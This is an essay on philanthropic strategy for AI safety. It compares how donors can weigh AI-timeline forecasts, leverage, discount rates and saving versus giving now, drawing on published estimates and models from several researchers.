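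Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred years away. By this he means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He once thought he had no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about four fifths of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for timelines.

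The answer changes for a donor persuaded by the November forecasts. If transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps half its value, so a project that pays off immediately needs to be only half as good as the book to match it. The case for a broad distribution doesn't depend on Ord's median, though. Even in November, the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not arrive before 2028. Zvi, who takes 2027 seriously, says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails whenever AI takes longer. A set of grants can pass both tests even though few organisations do so alone.

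Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Ord that uncertainty is wide but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25 per cent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He also argued that effort does more good in short timelines because fewer people are working on the problem, the risk is higher, and it is easier to design work for a world that resembles today's.

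His third argument was that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. A donor can include this in the payoff profile by giving a testing group a reduced score for 2036 instead of zero. One reader doubted that such work is harmless in longer timelines, arguing that Anthropic and others have used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building advanced models, and so have sped up AI development. Another reader applied the same objection to people who fund those companies to reduce risk.

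By "most people" Greenblatt meant most of the available labour, adjusted for quality. His conclusion doesn't automatically apply to money, because an organisation has to hire someone before its funding can produce research. He was also sympathetic to the counterargument that more effort should go to long timelines if much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than prevent AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humanity), and if that work has more leverage in long timelines. He didn't accept either premise, but called himself very uncertain.

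### Levin's weights

In the newsletter Multiplier, Levin put numbers on both probability and leverage. He started from the timing of the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of these come before AI reaches any particular threshold, and others years afterwards. In conversation, Greenblatt had endorsed a split of roughly 15 per cent of decision importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036, and 40 per cent later. These dates are noticeably later than his dates for the automation of AI research.

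Levin then multiplied each share by leverage. He used 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods, and one third for everything after 2036, then rescaled the results to 100 per cent:

```
period         importance × leverage        weight

before 2029      15 × 3    =  45.0      45.0 / 103.3  =  44%
2029–2032        25 × 1    =  25.0      25.0 / 103.3  =  24%
2033–2036        20 × 1    =  20.0      20.0 / 103.3  =  19%
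after 2036       40 × 1/3  =  13.3      13.3 / 103.3  =  13%
                             -----
                             103.3
```

The weight on the period before 2029 rises from 15 per cent to 44, and the weight on the period after 2036 falls from 40 per cent to 13. Most of the change comes from the multipliers, which have weak support. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey. He calls the adaptation crude and says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He kept them because the arguments for larger ratios seemed about as good as those for smaller ones.

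He illustrates the method with someone who could either take an entry-level policy job now or spend January 2027 to December 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make their work 40 per cent more effective from then until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

The two options are equally good if transformative AI is assumed to arrive at the end of 2033, but the degree is slightly better when the probability is spread over several periods. The table shows the 2033 result, then applies decision importance and leverage to Levin's inputs. It leaves out the years after 2036, when the two options are equal.

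| What the person counts | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the end of 2033 | 7 | 5 × 1.4 = 7 |
| Decision importance | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63 |
| Decision importance with leverage | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | 43.5 × 1.4 = 61 |

Accounting for leverage reverses the decision, because the student would miss the period in which work counts for most. The degree gains 18 points from the later periods (40 per cent of 45) and loses 15 points times the early multiplier, so the job is better whenever that multiplier is above 1.2, even if it is well below 3.

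A grant to a training programme resembles the degree, since it achieves little at first and more later. Levin adds that the degree is a fairly flexible investment. It still helps if nothing decisive happens before 2029, and unlike research written for a long timeline, it doesn't depend on guessing correctly what AI will look like in 2037. So if a donor is choosing between two organisations whose benefits both come late, a training programme may be more likely to stay useful than a research agenda built around one prediction.

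The payoff entries for each organisation depend on whether a donor uses Levin's weights or arrival probabilities. Levin's weights describe when important decisions happen, whereas the forecasts describe when a capability arrives, and a decision in 2028 can shape an AI system that arrives in 2033. With Levin's weights, each entry should be what the organisation contributes to decisions made during that period, and with arrival probabilities, it should be what the organisation has achieved by the time transformative AI arrives. A testing tool that goes out of date in 2030 might influence an important company decision in 2028, so it could score well on the first measure for 2028 and poorly on the second for 2033.

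The shares also predate METR's report on Anthropic. If a donor now raised the pre-2029 period's share of decision importance from 15 to 40 per cent, and reduced the other shares in proportion, the period's weight after applying Levin's multipliers would rise from 44 to about 74 per cent.

### Risk reduction and the value of the future

Levin's reasons for the multipliers are about how much an effort can reduce risk. In Forethought's January 2026 note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that this is only half of the calculation:

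```
value of preventing takeover  =  reduction in the chance of takeover
                                 × value of the future if no takeover happens
```

Averting takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. MacAskill and Taylor therefore compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all of the future's value depends on getting close to the best possible outcome. They estimated humanity's chance of clearing each of four obstacles, given that it had cleared the ones before.

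The first obstacle is extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. The second is other catastrophes, such as war and engineered pandemics. The third is that too few people with power may start out with good enough values. The fourth is that those who do may go wrong later, for example by fixing their values too early or failing to strike bargains with people whose values differ.

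| Chance of clearing each obstacle | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Later failures | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
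| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figures are three to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more hopeful about people's values. That difference doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends on the ratio of each person's figures for the two dates. For Taylor, the future is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much with a 2035 arrival as with a 2027 one. For MacAskill, the ratio is 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54.

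These ratios are break-even points. Suppose a grant could lower the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035. For the 2027 scenario to have higher leverage, the same money would have to lower the chance by more than 1.29 points in that scenario on Taylor's numbers, or more than 1.54 on MacAskill's. Neither ratio includes how likely each date is, so the donor still has to multiply by those probabilities.

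The corresponding ratios between 2035 and 2045 are 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's should probably be about 1.75, because her four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14.

MacAskill and Taylor both give the middle date the highest value. A 2027 arrival probably means very rapid progress afterwards, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. A 2045 arrival gives institutions longer to prepare but makes it more likely that China leads. They put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 per cent if China gains a decisive advantage, well above their estimates for the United States. A donor who rejects that assumption would give 2045 a higher value than they do.

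The break-even ratios can correct Levin's multipliers. If his multiplier of 3 describes only how much more risk an effort can reduce before 2029, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 lowers it to 2.3 or 1.9. This correction is rough, because Levin's middle periods run from 2029 to 2036 and the Forethought estimate is for 2035 alone.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well exceed the break-even ratio, and so should favour shorter timelines. They are less convinced that funders exceed it. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it will be hard to find projects that can use tens of billions of dollars. By 2035, funders could have increased their spending gradually. They might also have longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under control, and AI labour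 can expand much faster than a human workforce. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders concentrate on timelines closer to 2035.

The argument also applies to a donor with $100,000, even though she doesn't have to find uses for tens of billions. If every good project in a short timeline already has enough money and can't find staff, another $100,000 adds little. To add more, she would have to know of a project that lacks money and already has people ready to start.

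An organisation's payoff profile already accounts for the time it needs to hire. If a donor also lowers the leverage of the 2027 timeline because organisations can't grow in time, they penalise slow-growing organisations twice.

The advice about 2035 also applies only to work to prevent takeover. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing an AI-assisted coup, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour long timelines, around 2045. Such work has value only if humanity avoids takeover, which they think is more likely if AI comes late. A donor who funds both kinds of work can keep one set of timeline weights and raise the estimated payoffs in long timelines for organisations doing the second kind.

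Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his figures for later failures. They had expected longer timelines to have more valuable futures, and changed their minds partly after considering China's influence. They add that "using a slightly different model, or creating these estimates on a different day" could easily have made short timelines rank highest. They think the idea of including the value of the future matters more than the numbers. Their ratios are therefore too fragile to decide between two organisations with similar scores, but they show that the higher risk in a short timeline isn't enough to give it higher leverage.

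### Which arguments apply to money

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists arguments for acting on shorter and on longer timelines. Some are about people's careers, and these change or no longer apply when the resource is money.

His first argument for shorter timelines is neglectedness, since each person matters more while the field is small. A similar argument works for money if each extra dollar adds less as total spending grows. Suppose donors spend $2 billion a year from the start of 2027, roughly the 2026 level, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent so far, as on the logarithmic curve. They will have spent $4 billion by the end of 2028, $12 billion by the end of 2032 and $38 billion by the end of 2045. The next dollar is then worth three times as much at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2032, and about a third as much at the end of 2045 as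 at the end of 2032.

These match Levin's multipliers, but partly by luck. Counting the roughly $2.4 billion that the main funders gave or planned for 2025 and 2026 reduces the first multiplier from 3 to about 2.3, though rising budgets would push it back up. The curve also assumes that organisations can turn money into work at every date. If they can't hire before 2029, the extra dollar does much less than the curve implies, so neglectedness is a stronger argument for labour than for money.

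Predictability also favours short timelines, because people know more about the companies, governments and technology that would matter in 2028 than about those that would matter in 2040. This applies to money as much as to labour, since a donor chooses projects with the same limited knowledge. But it affects some organisations more than others. A group that develops tests for one company's models depends on such predictions much more than a training programme does, so payoff profiles should account for the difference.

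Delaney argues from option value that it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the other way round. If someone prepares for 2028 and nothing decisive happens, they still have their skills and time to make a new plan. Delaney notes an exception for community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. Money differs from labour because a donor can't recover a grant after spending it. She can redirect next year's giving, but she can keep her options open with this year's money only by holding some of it back, whether she would otherwise fund a short-timeline project or a long one.

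Two of Delaney's arguments for longer timelines are mostly about careers. The first is that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. This doesn't apply to money, though money can earn a return, which a donor can account for in the discount factor. The second concerns serial work, where tasks have to happen one after another, such as the steps towards some international agreements. Delaney says that people whose talents suit this work have to rely on longer timelines. A donor can fund any kind of work, whatever her own talents, but her money can't shorten a sequence of negotiations much. Because of this delay, she should lower the payoffs of organisations that do serial work without changing the leverage of the timeline.

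Political tractability also depends on what the donor funds. Delaney suggests that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation, it may be more realistic to plan for a later government. In that case, an organisation that lobbies the US government would achieve less in the near term, but there would be little effect on a technical group whose tools companies adopt voluntarily.

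The level of risk, by contrast, affects money and labour equally, and Delaney argues that it can favour either short or long timelines. If overall risk is fairly low, much of it may lie in unusually short timelines, so effort should go there, which he calls "firefighting". If risk is very high, a short timeline may be close to hopeless, so effort should go to the longer timelines in which humanity has a real chance. He calls this "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games for playing as though the cards that could still save you will come.

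Both arguments can come from the same curve. Delaney refers to a logistic model, in which effort makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely and very little when either is almost certain. In that model, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to S × (1 − S), where S is the chance of success. The following chances are invented:

| Donor's view | Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Where extra effort does more |
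|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Early, by a factor of 4.4 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 30% | Late, by a factor of 4.4 |

The optimist and the pessimist agree that a late arrival is safer, but the optimist should give short timelines more leverage than long ones, while the pessimist should give them less. A donor who expects very high risk therefore can't cite that risk alone as a reason to favour short timelines. For donors with intermediate views, the difference in leverage may be close to zero. If the chance of a good outcome were 40 per cent with an early arrival and 60 per cent with a late one, the leverage would be the same in both cases.

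Delaney's last argument, that the very best futures may be easier to reach with more time, also applies to money. MacAskill and Taylor's estimate already includes this as the value of the future, so a donor who has used their ratios would count it twice by adding it separately.

Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. If each of Greenblatt's decision-importance shares is spread evenly over its period, the 30th percentile falls in mid-2031. Half of Levin's total weight falls before early 2030, about the 22nd percentile of Greenblatt's shares, so Levin's multipliers favour short timelines somewhat more than Delaney does.

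Delaney calls his percentile very simplistic and says that in theory people should consider the impact of their actions across all timelines. A donor comparing organisations has to, because programmes with first results in 2033 and 2040 would both score zero if the donor considered only an arrival in mid-2031.

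## Choosing a discount rate and deciding how much to hold back

Each timeline weight includes a discount factor, d_t, as well as probability and leverage. Donors discount later results for several reasons, most of which the formula already covers elsewhere. These reasons also affect how much money to hold back, because a donor who waits gives up earlier results for later ones.

### What a discount rate can stand for

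Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Of 377 respondents, 44 per cent reported no pure time preference, and 10 per cent reported a rate of 5 per cent a year or more.

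A better reason to discount later successes is that another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, could destroy the benefits of AI safety work before transformative AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, mainly to account for risks of this kind, and gives 0.5 to 5 per cent as the plausible range. At 2 per cent, a success in 2100 is worth 21 per cent of a success in 2022. One reader thought 2 per cent was far too high.

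Some kinds of work also go out of date much faster than others. Cook and Corlouer guess that research loses 3 per cent of its value each year, and so half its value in 23 years, while influence over AI developers loses half its value in less than three years. A single discount rate would treat the two alike, so a donor should account for obsolescence in each organisation's payoff profile.

Somebody else may solve the problem first. If AI companies will build good testing tools by 2033 anyway, a grant for such tools adds little in later timelines, and the donor should lower the payoffs for those timelines. If others are equally likely to do the work in every timeline, the counterfactual share already accounts for that chance.

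Finally, AI may arrive before the work produces results. The payoff profile already lists a low payoff for any timeline that ends too soon, and that payoff is weighted by the timeline's probability.

The term d_t only has to account for pure time preference and other catastrophes. For a donor with no pure time preference and a 2 per cent annual rate, a result in ten years counts for 82 per cent as much as the same result today. At 0.5 per cent it counts for 95 per cent, and at 5 per cent for 61 per cent. All three rates change the weights much less than Levin's multiplier of 3 for the period before 2029.

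### Counting the arrival of AI only once

Some donors turn the chance that AI arrives too soon into a yearly rate, because a rate is easy to apply. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the rate depends only on the median:

```
yearly rate  =  ln 2 / median  =  0.693 / median

median 5 years away       13.9% a year
median 10 years away       6.9% a year
median 20 years away       3.5% a year
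```

These rates compound continuously, so the chance of arrival within any single year is slightly lower, at 12.9, 6.7 and 3.4 per cent.

A constant annual chance fits few real forecasts. With Ord's median of 2038, it gives an 80 per cent range of about two to 40 years, whereas his own range extends to 100 years.

The discount rate is a substitute for timeline weights, and a donor who uses both counts the same risk twice. Suppose the median estimate for AI's arrival is ten years away, a testing group needs one year to get results, and a training programme needs eight. The chance that AI arrives after the results is 93 per cent for the testing group and 57 per cent for the training programme. If the programme would do twice as much good per dollar once it had results, its expected value is 1.15 against the testing group's 0.93, so it is the better choice. A donor who then also discounts at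 6.9 per cent a year gets 0.66 for the programme and 0.87 for the testing group, and wrongly chooses the testing group.

This mistake is easy to make with a borrowed figure, such as CAIS's 20 per cent rate for training programmes, if somebody has already raised that figure to allow for short timelines.

### The reserve as one more candidate

A donor can treat a reserve as another organisation asking for money. Like the others, it has a payoff in each timeline:

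```
payoff of the reserve in timeline t

   =  0                         if AI arrives before the money can have an effect
   =  (1 + r)^n · k · b_t       otherwise
```

Here n is the number of years the donor waits, r is the yearly investment return after inflation, and b_t is what her best grant would achieve in that timeline. The factor k measures how much better she will choose after learning more, and equals 1 if she learns nothing.

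Suppose a donor waits two years and earns 5 per cent a year, turning each dollar into $1.10. Suppose also, for simplicity, that grants take effect immediately. If the chance of AI arriving is constant and the median is ten years away, there is a 13 per cent chance that it arrives while she waits, so the reserve has an expected value of 1.10 × 0.87 = 0.96 of a grant made today. Her later grants would need to do only 4 per cent more good per dollar to make up for this. With a median of five years, they would need to do 20 per cent more. With a median of 20 years, the reserve is worth 3 per cent more than a grant made today, even if she learns nothing. If nothing else changes, waiting is therefore better when the investment return is higher than the yearly chance of arrival.

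Under Levin's weights, a donor loses much more by waiting. The weights put 44 per cent of the total before 2029, so a donor who holds money from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029 gives up that 44 per cent. Her later grants then have to do 1.6 times as much good per dollar. This somewhat overstates the loss, since an organisation that gets the money in 2027 also misses some early decisions while it hires.

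Better information rarely helps that much. Suppose a donor is choosing between two organisations, one of which does twice as much good as the other, but she doesn't know which. Choosing at random would achieve 1.5 units of good on average, and choosing the better one would achieve 2. The ratio, k, is therefore 1.33, so under Levin's weights even learning for certain which is better wouldn't justify a two-year wait. With a constant chance of arrival and a median ten years away, much weaker evidence would justify the same wait.

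A donor who holds money back to wait for information should be able to name what she expects to learn and when. For example, the proposed near-miss comparison of training-programme applicants would take about 18 months. If nobody is running that comparison, she can't expect to learn its result by waiting.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer asked how fast funders should spend if they want to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They treat all the money for AI safety as the budget of one funder, who decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to keep. With their central guesses filled in, the model is:

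```
money           M'  =  r(t)·M − x_R − x_I
research        R'  =  x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R
influence       I'  =  x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 · c(t) − 0.25·I

preparedness    S   =  (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)
success         Q   =  1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S0)))
objective       U   =  ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−d·t) dt
```

The first three lines show how the stocks of money, research and influence change over time. Money earns a return r(t), which starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence.

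The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget in a given year yields only 23 per cent more research, and doubling the influence budget yields only 15 per cent more influence, so the funder loses a lot by spending everything at once. Existing influence makes further influence easier to gain, but competition, represented by the term c(t), makes it more expensive. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 per cent as much influence as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2 per cent as much.

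Research and influence determine preparedness, S. The parameter ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if it is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. The model uses 0.3, on the reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

The chance of success, Q, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The constant l sets how steep the curve is, and S0 is the level of preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely. A small increase in preparedness raises Q 2.8 times as much when Q is 50 per cent as when it is 10 per cent, and 250 times as much as when it is 0.1 per cent.

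The last line multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then, discounts it at rate d, and sums over all dates. Since p(t) already accounts for timelines, d covers only other reasons for discounting. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

The table gives the resulting average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is how much better the schedule does than spending 4 per cent of capital every year. Some of the hard cases appear as ranges because the published text gives more than one value for them.

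| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely to come soon, but more slowly if it is likely to come late. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder on the flat part of the curve gains little from small improvements, so with enough time it does better to let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. In the hard case with a 2050 median, a funder who spends 4 per cent instead of the best rate loses only about 2 per cent.

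Raising the discount rate from 0.5 to 2 and then to 5 per cent moves spending earlier. For an arrival in 2040, success keeps 91, 70 and 41 per cent of its value at these rates. Starting with more money also makes it best to spend faster, because the funder can reach the steep part of the curve straight away. But ten times the money only about doubles the objective, from 0.32 to 0.67.

In this model, saving for long timelines usually makes no sense when AGI is likely to come soon. It makes sense only when the chance of success is tiny now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median date for AGI is 2030, but the chance of success in 2022 is only 0.1 per cent. Saving in such a case is close to what Delaney calls "playing to your outs".

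Even a funder whose median forecast is 2050 should spend heavily at once if research can't replace influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer think this case deserves more study, because a funder who waits can't choose this option later.

The rates in the table assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is and roughly when AGI will come. Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random and looked for spending schedules that do well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He used few random samples and called the results preliminary, but uncertainty about the inputs seems to favour a much lower rate than the 35 per cent at the top of the range.

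### How far to trust the model in 2026

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook estimated them himself and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. If universities and AI companies do a lot of safety research without this money, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters, and the model can represent that only crudely. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't be used to evaluate campaigns to slow AI down.

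The model can include a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder spends part of its remaining money. Trammell pointed out an error in this part. Cook has since acknowledged that the part is "subtly problematic" and that he has not recomputed the results. The rates in the table assume no fire alarm. Still, one reviewer found mistakes that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable, and he recommended the model as a starting point for somebody willing to check every detail.

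Three of the model's inputs are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in effective altruism had $32.3 billion and that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI safety. More than half of the total was Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which he lost within weeks when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Wealth from AI has since more than made up for the loss. The thirteen funders that Manifund lists expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026 alone, nearly half of the $4 billion the model starts with.

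The growth rate had the same problem. Cook and Corlouer derived 21 per cent a year from the rise in total wealth since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same calculation gives 6 or 7 per cent. The fortunes that now fund AI safety depend heavily on a few AI companies, so neither figure is a good guide to growth over the next five years.

The clearest change is that timelines have shortened. In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2040, 18 years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years away. The closest match is now the table's first column, where the median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Shorter timelines and more money both raise the best spending rate in the model, so the rates in the middle column are probably too low for 2026. However, the model doesn't account for the shortage of grantmakers and staff,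 which limits how fast anyone can spend well.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun with current inputs. Cook's later study takes up a separate question, the value of knowing timelines.

The rates describe what all funders together should spend, so an individual donor shouldn't copy them. If the field spends 3 per cent a year and ought to spend 12, a donor with $50,000 should give all of it now rather than 12 per cent, because the field's total spending will still be too low. If the field is already spending too fast, she should hold everything back.

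### Other answers to the same question

Another model gives much lower spending rates. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If AGI turns out safe, the funder benefits from whatever money is left. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2050, the best rate is at most about 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5 per cent for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

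Part of the difference from Cook and Corlouer comes from the value this model places on leftover money. An earlier version counted only the chance of survival, as theirs does, and the best spending rates were much higher. A donor who expects money to be very useful after AGI arrives therefore has a reason to save that doesn't depend on timelines.

Trammell's paper has a simple rule for a single funder with a constant discount rate:

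```
share of the budget to spend each year  =  (r·γ − r + δ) / γ
```

In this rule, r is the investment return, δ is the discount rate, and γ sets how quickly returns diminish. A γ of 1 gives a logarithmic curve, and 0.5 gives the square root. If work keeps its value and helps whenever AI arrives later, a donor can use the yearly chance of arrival as δ. That doesn't count the risk twice, because the rule contains no timeline weights. With an investment return of 5 per cent:

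| Median arrival | δ | Spend each year, logarithmic curve | Spend each year, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 13.9% | 13.9% | 22.7% |
| 10 years away | 6.9% | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| 20 years away | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

On the logarithmic curve, the spending rate equals the discount rate, whatever the investment return. A higher return makes saved money more productive, but it also lets the funder spend more today and still have as much later, and the two effects cancel out.

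Most of Trammell's paper is about funders who support the same cause but have different discount rates. In the simplest case, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones do all the later spending. The impatient funders gain from going first because they can spend down their money knowing that others will pay later. Trammell (2020) had found that a patient donor often does best by only investing, unless rich enough to subsidise what the others spend later.

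In AI safety, a donor with long timelines is in the position of the patient funder, even if she has no pure time preference. If most of the money belongs to people who expect AI by 2030, they will pay for the urgent work and she can save hers for the 2030s. But Trammell assumes a single good that anyone can buy at any time. No donor in 2036 can buy a researcher ten years of experience, so someone with long timelines may still need to fund training now.

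Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) argues that people see distant problems poorly, so research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early. Ord thought that recruiting people, improving their skills or correcting the field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also thought that work that has to happen in a long sequence needs an early start, though he was least certain of this. Poor foresight is less of a problem for money than for research, because a donor can spend money on whatever turns out to matter.

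Ord advised building up general resources first and doing more of the specific research in later decades. He relied on surveys that put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His own median estimate for transformative AI is now about 12 years away, so by the same reasoning the shift towards specific research should come much sooner. Researchers' time, unlike money, also can't be saved for later.

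Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified a similar choice between work for a world where AI comes before about 2035 and work for one where it comes in the fifty years after that. Based on his colleagues' median guesses, the early case was only 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But they judged current work to be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early case, and expected the late case to receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three numbers gives a factor of 3.3 in favour of work for the early case.

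His other calculation assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow, which removes the advantage the early case gets from having less time. That leaves the odds of 0.22 and a threefold advantage for early work because people had done less of it so far. Multiplying these gives 0.66, which favours late work by about one and a half to one. If the two cases are now equally likely, the results of the two calculations become 15 and 3, and both favour early work. The other guesses are just as old, but they would have to change a great deal to reverse this.

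### Giving now or waiting for the AI boom

Arguments for waiting have become bolder since 2022. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI speeds up its own development. They think investments could grow 10- to 100-fold, because markets don't seem to expect such an explosion. AI workers could also remove the hiring bottleneck that limits organisations today. On this view, donors don't have to spend all their money before AGI arrives, because they can still do a great deal of good afterwards.

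They also discuss reasons for doubt. New donors may crowd out those who waited, a richer world may offer worse giving opportunities, and donors' values may drift over the years. Giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation would guard against that drift. MacAskill worries that people may learn to give well on a large scale only through years of practice, which no amount of AI labour could shorten.

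According to Carol N's reply on Manifund, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5 per cent of the budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30 to 50 per cent is better. Her main argument is that future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all funding. If that donor waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion, other donors will be giving $1 trillion a year, making the donor's share about 1 per cent.

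Her trillion is an illustration, but funding has so far moved in the direction she described. The thirteen funders are on course to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so a donor who held money over from 2025 would have had to more than triple it in a year to keep the same share of total funding. The argument is weaker for work that the new donors won't support. People who became rich through Anthropic may not pay for campaigns to stop companies like Anthropic, so those campaigns could stay short of money.

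A very high investment return helps a large funder less than it seems to. If effect grows with the square root of spending, a hundred times the money does only ten times as much good. MacAskill and Davidson could reply that AI labour will change this relationship, because organisations could then expand without hiring people. Carol N objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment comes close to letting AI take over.

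Levin's weights are a rough check on the two percentages. If returns are logarithmic and each period's spending affects only that period's decisions, a funder should divide its money, measured in today's value, in proportion to the weights. If the weight for 2029 to 2032 is spread evenly over those years, about half of the total falls before the end of 2029. That share is at the top of Carol N's range and far from MacAskill's 5 per cent. It probably overstates the case for early giving, because Levin's multipliers partly reflect how little money the field had when Coefficient Giving's staff answered the survey behind them.

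The two sides agree on more than you might guess from their percentages. MacAskill expects the best use of money today to be grants that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N thinks ordinary grants largely do this already, since new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and evaluators can learn only from grants that somebody has made. The field's shortage of grantmakers supports her view. A donor who plans to give $1 billion in 2030 needs people who can assess proposals on that scale, and they will get better at it by assessing smaller ones first.

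The choice matters most for people who hold shares in AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and then let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the Center for Global Development, forecasts that the AI boom will bring $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy of all kinds within a few years.

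These shares are likely to rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when there is least time to use the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. In the fast case the shares triple, but only a third of the useful work is still possible when the holder sells. In the slow case they lose half their value and all the work is still possible. The shares gain 75 per cent on average, yet the expected good from waiting is

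```
0.5 × 3 × 1/3  +  0.5 × 0.5 × 1  =  0.75
```

of what the holder could do by selling and giving now. Waiting wins only if more than half of the useful work is still possible in the fast case. MacAskill and Davidson expect that it will be, whereas Carol N thinks donors should spend while people still have power to use. A holder who can't decide between them could sell and give a fixed part each year, which would also protect her from the collapse of a single company. Bankman-Fried's donors and grantees had no such protection in 2022.

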